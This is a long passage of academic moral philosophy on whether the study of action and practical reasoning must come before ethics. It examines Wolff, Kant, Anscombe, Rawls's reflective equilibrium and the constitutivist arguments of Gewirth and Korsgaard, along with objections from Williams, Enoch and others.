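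The derivation doesn't mention God's commands. Wolff accepted the consequence that people can become virtuous without revelation, and in 1721 he praised Confucian moral philosophy in a public address at the University of Halle. The theologians there were outraged, and two years later the king gave him forty-eight hours to leave Prussian territory or be hanged. The episode shows why a priority thesis might appeal to someone in Vandenberghe's position. If everybody wills, then people who disagree about religion or anything else might still find common grounds for their norms in an account of willing.

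Immanuel Kant thought the project could not work. In the preface to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785; Mary Gregor's translation, 1998), he explains why with an analogy from logic. General logic contains rules for all thinking. A detective who believes both that the butler was in London all night and that he was not breaks those rules, but she can't infer from them that the broken window must have had a cause. Kant held that people know independently of experience that every event has a cause, but he assigned such knowledge to transcendental philosophy, a separate inquiry that deals only with pure thinking. He thought universal practical philosophy resembled general logic because it covers every kind of willing, and so cannot supply the principles of a pure will, one that reason alone determines.

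An example from later in the book makes Kant's complaint clearer. A shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers may be honest because honesty is right or because a good reputation brings in trade. Kant says the Wolffians compare such motives only by their amount and ignore their different sources. They would find that the shopkeeper has two motives for charging fairly, perhaps one stronger than the other. But if he could cheat a passing stranger undetected, he would still have a duty to be honest even though his reputation would no longer give him a motive. Kant therefore calls the Wolffian concept of obligation "anything but moral".

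Kant has his own priority thesis. He says that the metaphysics of morals, the part of ethics that does not depend on experience, "must come first", and that there can be no moral philosophy without it. The empirical study of human beings comes afterwards, to help people recognise the cases to which moral laws apply and to give those laws some influence on what they do. Kant would have disapproved of Vandenberghe's wish to reunite the two parts, because he thought they needed different talents and that people who tried to do both at once were bunglers.

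One can reject Kant's demand for purity and still accept his point about generality. Ines, Karl and the manager who frightens nurses out of striking all have ends and reason about how to achieve them. A theory of what they have in common will be equally true of all three, so it is hard to see how it could show that the manager is acting wrongly. It could do so only if having ends and reasoning about them already committed every actor to some norm that the manager breaks, as constitutivists believe. Wolff avoids the difficulty by including perfection in his account of the will. His account yields no duties without it, but perfection is an evaluative notion, so by including it he has started doing ethics.

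Kant has shown only that the general study is not enough. Engineers need arithmetic even though nobody can derive the design of a bridge from it. His objection therefore counts against grounding moral principles in a theory of willing, but it leaves open whether philosophers should have such a theory before they start moral philosophy.

### Anscombe's moratorium

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed setting moral philosophy aside until there was an adequate "philosophy of psychology". As Cremaschi explains in *Anscombe on the Philosophy of Psychology as Propaedeutic to Moral Philosophy*, she meant the analysis of concepts such as action, intention, pleasure and wanting, not laboratory work. She argued that to prove that an unjust man is a bad man, one has to explain what makes justice a virtue. That requires an account of what sort of characteristic a virtue is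 and how it relates to the acts that display it. To give that account, one has to know what a human action is, and how a person's motives and intentions affect the description of what he does.

A dispute at Oxford shows why Anscombe thought descriptions so important. In 1956 the university decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe opposed the degree and wrote a pamphlet about it. Truman's defenders pointed out that he had not made the bombs or decided alone, and had merely signed an order. This was true, but the same act could also be truly described as putting ink on paper, approving his advisers' recommendation, or having some two hundred thousand civilians killed. Signing a document is not wrong in itself, but Anscombe held that choosing to kill civilians as a way of ending a war is murder,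 and that Truman committed murder by signing the order.

Anscombe blamed a mistaken idea of intention for making the milder descriptions seem sufficient. Many philosophers since Descartes had treated an intention as a mental event that a person can produce at will. If they were right, Truman could have thought hard about peace while he signed, and then said truthfully that he intended only peace. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe instead looks at how the things someone does are ordered as means and ends. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to fill a water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house, whose deaths will make a coup possible. He cannot remove the poisoning from his intention by concentrating on the coup, because the poisoning is his means to it.

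Anscombe used a shopping list to show how an actor's knowledge of what he is doing differs from an observer's. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Like the detective, a sociologist has to describe correctly what people do, but what counts as correct depends partly on what those people were trying to do.

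Anscombe thought the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had made a different mistake by defining intention so broadly that a person intends every consequence she foresees. Suppose Ines joins the strike to support her colleagues, and foresees that some patients will wait longer for pain relief. Rosa joins because she hopes that suffering patients will frighten the government. Both intend the patients to wait by Sidgwick's definition, but only Rosa does by Anscombe's, because the strike would serve Ines's purpose just as well if no patient waited. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that some acts are never permissible. Almost any policy in a war or an epidemic will foreseeably lead to somebody's death, so if foreseeing a death were the same as intending it, nobody could keep an absolute rule against intentionally killing the innocent.

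This is much better evidence for priority than Wolff's order of the sciences. Philosophers disagreed about intention, some of them were probably wrong, and a person who changed her mind about it might also change her mind about Rosa. So it meets the conditions of the narrower premise, but that may not be enough to justify setting aside the whole of moral philosophy.

Cremaschi finds it unclear whether Anscombe expected the moratorium to end. He sees the influence of both Wittgenstein and Thomas Aquinas in her words "at any rate until". Wittgenstein, her teacher, thought that philosophical problems disappear once people understand the language that gave rise to them, in which case "until" may mean "never". Aquinas's followers would expect a sound account of human nature to lead to an account of the virtues. Cremaschi also doubts that philosophers can easily move from value-neutral concepts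 such as action and intention to evaluative ones, a step that Anscombe left for later.

He takes a further objection from Onora O'Neill. Anscombe thought the difficulty of choosing the relevant description of an act was fatal to Kant and his successors, but Aristotelians also judge acts under descriptions, so they face it too. O'Neill adds that the difficulty mainly troubles spectators. A judge has to decide which of many true descriptions of a past act matters. Someone who is still deciding what to do has no finished act to describe, and can look for a course of action that satisfies her aims and principles. This seems to understate the difficulty for someone who is deciding. Ines has not struck yet, but she already has to ask whether striking would amount to abandoning her patients, because one of her principles forbids abandoning them.

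Anscombe's later work shows that an account of intention leaves much undecided. She condemned withdrawal during sex as a form of contraception, and Cremaschi objects that she judged a single physical act when her theory should have led her to see it as part of a shared life with many purposes. The two could agree about what the couple intended and still disagree about how much of the marriage belongs in the description of the act. Truman's case is similar. He intentionally signed his name and approved the recommendation. An account of intention can show that he also killed intentionally, but it does not explain why the killing matters more than the signing. Anscombe picked out that description because she already knew that killing innocent people is wrong.

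She also picked it out in 1956, a year before *Intention* and two years before she called for the moratorium. She was certain about Hiroshima before philosophers had sorted out the concept of action, and her certainty was one of her reasons for thinking that they had got it wrong. So at least one moral judgement came before her philosophy of action in the order of justification.

Cremaschi suggests that understanding actions is more a matter of sociology than of psychology, because giving reasons for what one does is a public practice with shared standards for what counts as an acceptable reason. Vandenberghe might welcome this suggestion. If he is right, the study that Anscombe wanted done before moral philosophy would be partly a job for sociologists, although their contribution would still not establish which actions are wrong.

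### Choosing a moral theory by its account of reasoning

In *Ethics Done Right*, a collection of essays, Elijah Millgram (2005) offers a way to choose between moral theories without defending any particular one. He thinks every moral theory relies on some view of how people reason about what to do, and that its structure and faults often come from that view. Sandis, in a review also titled *Ethics Done Right*, summarises Millgram's recommendation as defending an account of practical reasoning first, and then the ethical views that emerge from it.

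If all practical reasoning is means–end reasoning, like Karl's about his savings, then Kant's moral theory is in serious trouble, because he holds that reason can require an act whatever the actor wants. If Wiggins and Richardson are right that people also reason about what their ends consist in, then a moral theory that takes everyone's ends as given leaves out part of the subject. The method is attractive partly because we have plenty of evidence about reasoning that has nothing to do with morality. Philosophers have argued over utilitarianism for two centuries, but everybody has some experience of planning a career or a dinner. Millgram tries the method on John Stuart Mill's proof of the principle of utility, Kant's categorical imperative, Hume, and Iris Murdoch, among others.

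Richard Joyce, who reviewed the book, raised three difficulties. First, two moral theories might rest on the same account of reasoning. An egoist and a utilitarian could both accept that reasoning is only about means but disagree about whose happiness to pursue, so settling the nature of reasoning would not settle their dispute. Second, one moral theory might be compatible with several accounts of reasoning. A utilitarian could believe that reasoning is only about means, or could think that people must also work out what happiness consists in, so refuting one account would not refute utilitarianism. Third, it may be impossible to judge accounts of practical reasoning without already having a moral outlook.

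Millgram does not answer these questions directly. He offers the essays to show that the method can work, and expects readers to be convinced by how closely particular theories and accounts of reasoning fit together. That is a fair response to the first two difficulties, which depend on how close the fit is. Even if the fit is loose, the method could still eliminate some theories, because a theory that required a kind of reasoning nobody could perform would be a bad guide to life.

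The third difficulty, that people's moral views can influence their theory of reasoning, is more serious for anyone who wants practical philosophy to come first. It does not affect every test. Jagannathan objects to a theory of deliberation that Charlene settled on law without deciding to do anything, and this objection assumes nothing about right and wrong. Karl's case is harder. Vogler would say that he reasons perfectly well, while a Kantian would say that he fails to see a reason that is plainly there. It is difficult to decide between them without being influenced by the thought that a nurse ought to care about a patient's pain. Moral views are most likely to affect a theory of reasoning on this question, where Kantians most need it to be neutral.

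### Rawls and starting in the middle

John Rawls (1975) recommended the opposite policy in *The Independence of Moral Theory*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. He distinguished moral theory from moral philosophy as a whole. Moral theory compares moral conceptions such as utilitarianism, including how they are structured and how well they fit people's considered judgements. Moral philosophy also includes questions about what moral words mean, whether anyone can have moral knowledge, and what persons are. Rawls thought that moral theorists could make progress while all these other questions remained open, though philosophers have often supposed that one of them had to be answered first.

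The method he proposed is called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from her considered judgements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those she makes when she has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. For example, she should know the relevant facts, and she should not be frightened or stand to gain from her answer. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either one, and she continues until her principles and judgements agree.

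For example, most people judge that the daydreaming driver deserves blame for running the red light. Many also like the principle that people deserve blame only for what they choose to do, but she did not choose to run it. One could give up the judgement and excuse her, or revise the principle to say that people deserve blame for what they do or fail to do when they were able to take care. The revised principle supports blaming the driver but not someone who had a sudden seizure at the wheel. If it also implied that people deserve blame for forgetting things because they are ill, it would need further revision.

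Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In narrow equilibrium, one only tidies up one's existing judgements. In wide equilibrium, one considers all the serious alternatives and the arguments for them, and may end up with quite different convictions. Theories from outside ethics are also relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a person's principles of justice may depend on her views about agency, which may in turn depend on her views about free will. So Rawls's method does not exclude the theory of action. A philosopher might read *Intention* partway through her inquiry and revise her views about bombing as a result. She might equally reject a theory of intention because it implied that Truman had only signed his name.

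Defenders of the method mostly refuse to fix standards of justification in advance, because they think those standards should also be open to revision. But the philosopher Norman Daniels added a condition that bears directly on Vandenberghe. A background theory gives a moral principle extra support only if the theory has grounds other than the judgements the principle already explains. Suppose a sociologist is convinced that exploitation is wrong, and for that reason alone defines an actor as someone with a right not to be exploited. She cannot then cite the nature of actors as further evidence against exploitation, because she would be counting the same conviction twice. To support her view, practical philosophy must rest partly on something other than that conviction, such as evidence about how people deliberate, but it does not have to come first.

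People who use the method deliberate and evaluate the whole time, but it doesn't follow that deliberation must be studied first. They can use these capacities without a theory of them, just as a bookkeeper can add up a column without deciding what numbers are.

Rawls's own theory of justice raises a more interesting doubt. He argues for his principles by imagining people who choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, their social position or their idea of a good life. To describe this choice, he has to say what the choosers want and how they reason, so he appears to need an account of practical reasoning after all. He would reply that he did not settle the description beforehand. As Mikhail (2011) shows in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Rawls first introduces reflective equilibrium as a way of choosing among such descriptions.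 If the imagined choosers adopted a principle that almost everyone found unjust on reflection, he could change his description of the choosers. The account of reasoning and the judgements about justice correct each other, so neither comes first.

Some critics thought that Rawls had turned ethics into a branch of psychology, and he gave them some reason to think so. In the 1975 address, he compared the moral theorist to an observer who sets out the structure of other people's moral conceptions. He added that someone who studies her own conception must keep studying it separate from holding it. A sociologist might conclude from this that an accurate description of people's sense of justice would also justify it. Mikhail thinks that one set of principles can both describe and justify, but he points out that Rawls also required that the principles be rational to choose. Without that requirement,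 an accurate description of the moral sense of a slave-owning society might seem to vindicate slavery.

### Whether ethics depends on what a person is

Work on personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time, soon challenged the independence that Rawls claimed. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, contrasted two answers. On the Simple View, being the same person is a special further fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, it is a matter of degree and consists in more specific facts, such as connections of memory and character. Parfit thought that people who moved from the first view to the second might also have reason to change their moral principles. For example, if a man of seventy has little in common with the man who made a promise at twenty, it may be less clear that the promise still binds him.

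Samuel Scheffler examined how much such an argument could achieve. Darwall's *Scheffler on Morality and Ideals of the Person* (online 2020) is a reply to a paper that Scheffler gave in 1980. According to Darwall, Scheffler held that the Complex View could not establish utilitarianism or any other moral theory, and could at most weaken people's attachment to utilitarianism's competitors. A similar limit applies to priority claims in general. A discovery about persons or actors can remove a reason for holding a moral principle, if the reason depended on a mistake, without showing which principle to hold instead.

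In the late 1970s, Scheffler also wrote a short paper about moral independence and the original position, Rawls's name for the imagined choice behind the veil. Rawls later said in *Political Liberalism* that the paper had influenced the development of his views, which puzzled some readers. In *Moral Independence Revisited* (2023), Scheffler used Rawls's lectures and their correspondence from those years to explain what Rawls had been thinking. By 1980 Rawls was giving the idea of the person a much larger place in his theory. He came to describe citizens as free and equal people with a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise an idea of the good. He presented this as a political description that people with different metaphysical beliefs could share.

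Rawls's citizens deliberate and evaluate, so in one respect he ended up closer to Vandenberghe than he began. But their freedom and equality were already part of his view of justice, and he did not derive his idea of these citizens from an earlier, neutral science of action. Moral philosophers may well need an idea of the actor, but they can develop it along with their principles.

Premise 4 holds only in a limited form, as a claim about the order of inquiry. The answers to some moral questions depend on a disputed point about intention, ability or reasoning, and we have to deal with that point first, at least provisionally. Suppose a sociologist tells the owner of a cleaning company that he is exploiting his staff. He answers that he pays what the market requires, and that although he can see they are poor, he has never intended them to be. Before she can reply, she has to know whether people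 are responsible only for what they intend, or also for what they foresee and could prevent. Anscombe's sort of philosophy will help her with this, and it may show that his excuse is a bad one. But it won't establish what a fair wage would be, or why he owes the cleaners one.

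## Do norms follow from being an actor?

The owner of the cleaning company might admit that he foresaw his staff's poverty and could have prevented it, and still ask why he ought to have done so. Kant's objection to Wolff left open one way to answer the owner from the theory of action alone. If everyone who acts is committed to some moral norm just by acting, then the owner is committed to it whatever he wants. Philosophers call this view constitutivism, because it makes following the norm, or at least aiming at it, part of what constitutes an action. If constitutivists are right, practical philosophy in the narrow sense comes before moral philosophy in justification, which is what a critical sociologist most needs.

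The American philosophers Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard made the two best-known attempts to derive duties towards other people from what it is to act. Both argue from the point of view of someone acting, and try to show that she must accept morality to be consistent.

### From purposes to rights

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Its steps are in the first person because each is meant to be one that an actor must accept to avoid contradicting herself.

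1. I do something for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good, in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this or any other purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an actor with purposes.
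7. Therefore all actors have it.

A burglar can accept the first steps too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that "good" in step 2 need not mean morally good or even prudent, and a burglar thinks the silver is worth having. Freedom means controlling one's actions by one's own unforced, informed choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food, without which nobody can act for long. The second consists of keeping the abilities one has, which theft, broken promises and slander can reduce. The third consists of increasing those abilities, for example through education and income.

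The right in step 5 is only prudential, because the burglar bases it on his own needs. It becomes a moral right at step 7, where he also has to grant it to the householder, whose well-being includes keeping her silver. Gewirth concludes that everyone must respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own. He thinks he has not broken David Hume's rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is", because he starts from the actor's own value judgement.

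Strictly, the argument would show only that every rational actor must *believe* that all actors have these rights. This gap did not worry Gewirth, because he thought there could be no better reason to follow a principle than being unable to reject it consistently. That seems fair, and if all seven steps held, the burglar would have few objections left.

### How much an actor has to value

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams objects to step 2, arguing that a person can want something and pursue it without thinking it good, because "good" implies a point of view, however hazy, that other people could share. A man writing a spiteful letter may see nothing good in sending it. But he still needs the freedom to write it, so Gewirth could probably do without step 2. Williams agrees that actors want freedom, though not unlimited freedom, since someone who faced no restrictions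 would have nothing to reason about.

Donald Regan argues that an actor need not value as broad a freedom as Gewirth supposes. Karl, who wants only money, needs to be free to work and save, but he has no use for freedom of worship. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends Gewirth by arguing that prudence requires people to identify with the role of an actor in general. Karl might become religious one day, so he has some reason to keep his freedom of worship. But if he thinks this unlikely, he might reasonably sell it for a good price. The disagreement matters because step 7 will not produce the same list of rights for everyone if different actors need different freedoms.

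### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Alasdair MacIntyre accepts that actors need freedom and well-being, but in *After Virtue* (1981) he objects to Gewirth's inference from this need to a right. If I have a right to something, then other things being equal, people ought not to stop me from having it, whether or not it is good for me. This does not follow if I only need it. For example, a patient may need a kidney to survive, but that need alone does not give her a right to her neighbour's.

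MacIntyre also objects on historical grounds that people can claim rights only where there are already social rules about who is entitled to what. Without such rules, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque in a society that had no money. Later in the same chapter, in a passage that Church Life Journal reprinted as *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests*, he adds that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" until about 1400. He admits that this doesn't show that there were no rights, but he compares belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns.

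Gewirth answers a similar objection in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, where he points out that slaves have claimed a right to freedom from masters they had no agreement with. This shows that a right does not depend on the consent of the person violating it. MacIntyre could reply that the slaves lived in societies with property and contracts, and had learned from these what an entitlement was. His historical objection therefore has some force, but the kidney example does not depend on history and is harder for Gewirth to answer.

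Gewirth defends step 5 by arguing that anyone who rejects it contradicts himself. If the burglar denies that he has a right to freedom, he must deny that other people ought to leave him free. He must then accept that they may interfere, and so that it is permissible for him not to have his freedom. But at step 4 he held that he must have it.

Martin Golding, one of Gewirth's critics, replied that an amoralist can decline to talk about rights at all, neither claiming a right nor denying that he has one. Williams makes the same point by comparing morality with law. If a legal system does not mention something, we can usually infer that it is allowed, but where there is no law, silence "is simply silence". A burglar does not have to give the police permission to arrest him; he can just run away. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that if a tiger attacked him,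 he would defend "not my right, but myself".

Gewirth foresaw this reply. He argues that even an amoralist whose life is in danger must accept that he ought to do whatever will save it. It follows, according to Gewirth, that he ought to be free to do it, and so other people ought not to stop him. Suppose the burglar is on a burning roof and can survive only by jumping to the next one. He has every reason to jump, and to want the way clear. But if a rival burglar who would be glad to see him dead is standing in the way, the argument doesn't show that the rival has a reason to move, because it goes from an "ought" about the burglar's reasons to an "ought" about someone else's. Gewirth says that other people can understand such a claim, but they can understand what someone needs without having a reason to provide it.

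Williams traces the mistake to an ambiguity in calling a demand reasonable. The burglar demands that nobody keep him out, and the householder demands that nobody break in. Each demand is reasonable in the sense that it serves the purposes of the person making it. To be consistent, the burglar must admit that the householder's demand is as reasonable as his own, but he need not obey it. A chess player can likewise see that her opponent ought to take her bishop, and hope that he doesn't notice. Williams thinks Gewirth goes wrong before step 7, when he lets the burglar claim a right. He accepts step 7 itself, because if being an actor were enough to give the burglar a right, it would be enough to give the householder one too.

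In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Deryck Beyleveld (2011) tries to repair step 5 by imagining that Albert treats Brenda's needs exactly as he treats his own. Albert would then have to grant her a right to what she needs in order to act. Since he has only extended to Brenda the attitude he takes to himself, Beyleveld infers that this attitude must already amount to claiming a right. But Albert's attitude to his own needs gives *Albert* a reason to protect them, and extending it to Brenda gives him a reason to protect hers as well. Neither attitude gives Brenda a reason to do anything for Albert, so he has not claimed a right against her.

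Beyleveld's argument is more successful with people who already regard others as their equals, including anyone who accepts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If they agree that every actor needs certain things to act, they can hardly leave those things unprotected. But their commitment to equality does not come from the theory of action.

### Why deliberating does not make people impartial

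A Kantian could say that Gewirth should have begun with what actors are instead of what they need. Kant thought that a moral actor's true self was outside time and causality. Williams tries to build a more modest version of the argument. In this version, people who act for reasons can step back from their desires and consider whether to act on them. A person who does this sees herself as one actor among many. She no longer looks at things from the standpoint of her own desires, or of anyone else's, so she is impartial and will want rules that harmonise everybody's interests.

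Williams thinks this would be right if Ines were thinking about matters of fact. If she wonders whether strontium is a metal, she may ask "What should I think about this?", but "What should anyone think about this?" would do just as well, because the question is about strontium, not her. If she and Rosa reach opposite answers, one of them is wrong. So stepping back from her prejudices does bring her to a standpoint anyone could share.

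Ines's question about what to do on Thursday is different. The action will be hers and will result partly from her desires and deliberation, so she can't replace "I" with "anyone". She can ask what anyone in her position should do, but her position includes her debt to her colleagues and her family's need for the money. The hospital manager may deliberate just as carefully from his position and conclude that he should try to keep the nurses at work. Neither has to be mistaken. Ines is still the person who has her desires after she steps back to look at them, and stepping back does not by itself make her "acquire the motivations of justice".

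Williams adds that if the reflecting self were detached from every desire, it would have no obvious reason to want anyone's desires satisfied, including its own. He also denies that anybody is a rational actor "and no more". Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own advantages. That question may be a good test for someone who already cares about justice, but a powerful man who doesn't care about it will think it absurd to decide what to do by pretending he has no power.

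Williams concludes that "there is no route to the impartial standpoint from rational deliberation alone". There could still be truths about what people owe each other. If there are any, Ines and the manager can ask whether nurses owe their patients an uninterrupted service and expect to reach the same answer as each other, just as they might with a question about strontium. But their thinking would be impartial because they were seeking a moral truth, not because they were deliberating.

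### From practical identity to the value of humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard gives the individual's own point of view more weight than Gewirth did. Her argument can be set out in six steps.

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them.
2. A desire therefore gives someone a reason to act only if she endorses acting on it.
3. She decides what to endorse by reference to a practical identity, which is a description, such as "nurse" or "mother", under which she values herself.
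4. She could give up most of her practical identities, but she cannot do without any at all, because she is human, and human beings need reasons in order to act.
5. If she takes any practical identity to give her reasons, she must value her own humanity, since that is where her need for such identities comes from.
6. Reasons are not private, so she must also value the humanity of other people.

The first three steps resemble what Frankfurt and Taylor say about how people judge their own desires. If Ines would rather stay in bed than go to work, she can ask whether a nurse should act on that desire, and her being a nurse may decide the answer. Korsgaard grants that these steps do not amount to morality. A person who endorses a desire commits herself to a principle, but the principle might cover only the desire of the moment, as with Frankfurt's wanton, or only her own life, as with an egoist.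 A moral law has to cover all rational beings, and Korsgaard needs steps 4 to 6 to establish such a law.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated the problem with an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso's practical identity may require him to kill someone, and he would despise himself if he refused. Korsgaard accepted that he is under an obligation of a sort. But she thought that if he kept reflecting, he would be committed to valuing humanity and would have to give up his role. Whether that follows depends on steps 5 and 6.

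In step 5, Korsgaard infers that what makes it possible to value things is itself valuable. A mother may think herself worthless and her daughter precious. She could not value her daughter without being human, or without oxygen, but it doesn't follow that she values either. Korsgaard could reply that the mother treats her own judgement as authoritative. But people also trust a thermometer because they think it accurate, without having to think it precious.

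Even if the mother values her own humanity, Korsgaard still has to show that the mother must value other people's. Korsgaard appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that no one else could, even in principle, understand. Meanings are public, and she thinks reasons are too. If a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it, he cannot hear your words as mere noise. He realises that he would object if you did the same to him, that his objection would give you a reason to stop, and therefore that your objection gives him one.

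The argument uses "public" in two senses. A reason is public in the first sense if anyone can understand it, and in the second if everyone who understands it has a reason to act on it. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that reasons are public in the first sense, but Korsgaard needs them to be public in the second. The burglar knows why the householder wants to keep her silver, and waited until she was out for that reason. Many people would be moved by your question, and it is a good way to teach a child to be considerate. A tormentor who felt nothing would be callous, but he would not have misunderstood you. Korsgaard faces the same difficulty here as Gewirth did at step 5 of his argument.

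In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard starts instead from what makes an action belong to someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an action has to come from the whole person and not from some impulse in them. So a person, like a state, needs a constitution with procedures for deciding what to do. The person must also choose on principles that are universal in form, and Korsgaard argues that this leads to Kant's requirement that everyone could act on the same principle. Someone who acts on other principles produces a defective action, much as a bad builder produces a defective house. Since people can't avoid acting, Korsgaard thinks the question of why they should meet this standard "answers itself".

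A burglar could have a fairly orderly constitution, however, if he followed the principle of entering whenever he finds a window open and nobody at home. This principle covers every such occasion, but to satisfy Kant it would also have to be one on which everybody could act. Korsgaard tries to bridge this gap by comparing other people to one's own later self. If Ines decides on Monday to go on strike on Thursday, then on Thursday she has to treat Monday's reasons as reasons. Korsgaard thinks that if reasons can be shared across time in this way, they can also be shared between people. She may be right, but Ines has the same job, friends and bank account on Thursday as on Monday, while the burglar and the householder may have nothing in common except an interest in the same property.

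The encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that people need to be as unified as Korsgaard supposes. A state that insisted on making everything that happens within its borders its own act would be totalitarian. Democracies come close to this in wartime, but otherwise leave a great deal to markets and private citizens. Similarly, a person might get by with being loosely organised most of the time, and unify herself only when she has to.

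### Why be an actor at all?

David Enoch thinks constitutivism would fail even if one of these derivations succeeded. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines someone who agrees that nobody can be an actor without aiming at self-constitution, and that all of morality follows from this aim, but who isn't interested in being an actor. He is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an actor but lacks the aim. (The word is a play on "agent", the usual philosophical term for an actor.) Enoch says constitutivists must give him a reason to be an actor, and that they can't get one from the nature of acting.

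Enoch relies on a comparison with games. Someone is playing chess only if she is trying to checkmate her opponent, and this aim makes some moves better than others. But as Silverstein points out in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), the best move is no guide to what she should do if the building is about to collapse. Chess players have reason to follow the norms of chess only if they have reason to play.

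Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that acting differs from playing a game in two ways. Everyone who plays chess, keeps a shop or joins a strike is also acting, and so is anyone who gives these things up on purpose. A chess player can also stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an actor to consider whether acting is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of the ability to act for reasons. A shmagent who asks for a reason is therefore already doing what he claims not to care about. Ferrero allows that there could be creatures that really are indifferent to acting, but if one of them happened to make the sounds of Enoch's question, it would not be asking for a reason and so would pose no challenge.

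Enoch also considered an actor who accepts that he can't opt out, but takes part half-heartedly and under protest. In chess, for example, a man who moves the pieces only because someone is holding a gun to his head is pretending to play, and will cheat as soon as it suits him. Ferrero answers that pretending is itself something people do on purpose, so although a person can pretend to play chess without playing it, he can't pretend to be an actor without being one.

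J. David Velleman similarly says that someone who lacks the aim that is part of acting is not engaged in practical reasoning, and so can't demand reasons. He asks whether Enoch's character is trying to make an autonomous choice between acting and shmacting, or only an "autonomish shmoice". Paul Katsafanas makes the inescapability of action the core of constitutivism, and argues that any attempt to avoid acting would itself be an action.

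Silverstein defends constitutivism too, but thinks it a mistake to say that people can't escape from acting, since they do it every night when they fall asleep. They may have to act in order to escape, but that does little to show that they can't escape. A person also has to do something in an office in order to leave it, and people can still leave offices. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, which uses Gewirth's terms, instead counts a sleeper as still an actor, though one who is not acting at the moment. But even on that description, people can escape being actors by dying.

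Silverstein instead distinguishes two people who might ask Enoch's question. An actor can sensibly ask whether to go on being one, for example when deciding whether to take a general anaesthetic or throw herself on a grenade to save her friends. If acting has a norm of its own, she can use it to answer, and the answer may be that she should stop. Similarly, a law can require people to leave the country and still bind those who haven't yet left. A non-actor cannot do anything for a reason, so asking what reasons he has makes no more sense than asking what reasons a rock has. In Silverstein's view, to be a reason for action just *is* to be suitably related to the aim of acting, and that aim needs no further norm to give it authority.

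In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Hille Paakkunainen argues that constitutivism could be true even if nobody had a reason to be an actor. Similarly, people may not need a reason to be hungry to have a reason to eat. In *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), Leffler agrees with the standard reply that it would be self-defeating for actors to try to become shmagents, but thinks this reply overlooks shmagents who are considering whether to be actors.

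These replies deal fairly well with Enoch's imaginary character, but they do not help much with the burglar, who is not a shmagent, since he plans, weighs reasons and acts on them. To show that he must still be committed to respecting the householder, a constitutivist needs one of the derivations that Enoch granted for the sake of argument, and Gewirth's and Korsgaard's both fail at the step from one person to another. If she defines acting so that it requires that commitment, the burglar is not an actor, and by premise 2 nobody can give him moral advice or blame him for the theft. If she says instead that he acts, but defectively, he can ask why he should mind the defect, since he got what he wanted. Ferrero defends the general strategy but does not claim to have answered the burglar, because he leaves aside whether anyone can derive particular norms from the nature of acting.

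### One starting point, several moralities

Constitutivists also disagree about which norms follow from acting. Velleman holds that to act is to aim at making sense to oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls his position "kinda Kantian" because he expects people who want to understand themselves to simplify their ways over time and become more like the persons Kant described. They may, but a man who has long thought of himself as a burglar may find another burglary easier to make sense of than an honest job.

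Katsafanas takes his account from Nietzsche. He thinks all actions come from drives, which keep producing new objects of desire. A shopper who buys a shirt she longed for, for example, loses interest in it and soon wants another. People driven in this way are always seeking resistance to overcome, so if they approve of what moves them, they are committed to preferring harder challenges that are still within reach. This would give the burglar some reason to choose the house with the better locks. Katsafanas's norm provides only one reason among others, so he could say that the burglar has better reasons to stay at home, but those reasons would have to come from something other than this norm. The encyclopedia also mentions a critic who points out that Schopenhauer believed in endless striving too, but thought it was terrible.

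One theorist finds something like Kant's morality in the structure of action, another finds a preference for difficulty, and Vogler finds only steps towards an end. All three agree that people act and deliberate, but this has not narrowed their disagreement about what people owe each other.

A theorist's assumptions can also affect what she counts as part of acting. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, discusses views on which the nature of human action sets the standard for acting well or defectively. She argues that common negative assumptions about disability distort people's ideas of that nature, with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as her main example. A theorist may assume that a good actor makes long plans and sticks to them, and so classify anyone who works in bursts and often changes course as defective. She may then miss the possibility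 that some disabled ways of acting are excellent in their own right. Paakkunainen thinks theorists may be able to avoid the distortion, but only by examining both their assumptions and the particular disabilities. If she is right, constitutivists cannot simply derive norms from the nature of the actor, because their account of that nature may already include norms they have assumed.

### Presupposing actors and deriving morality from them

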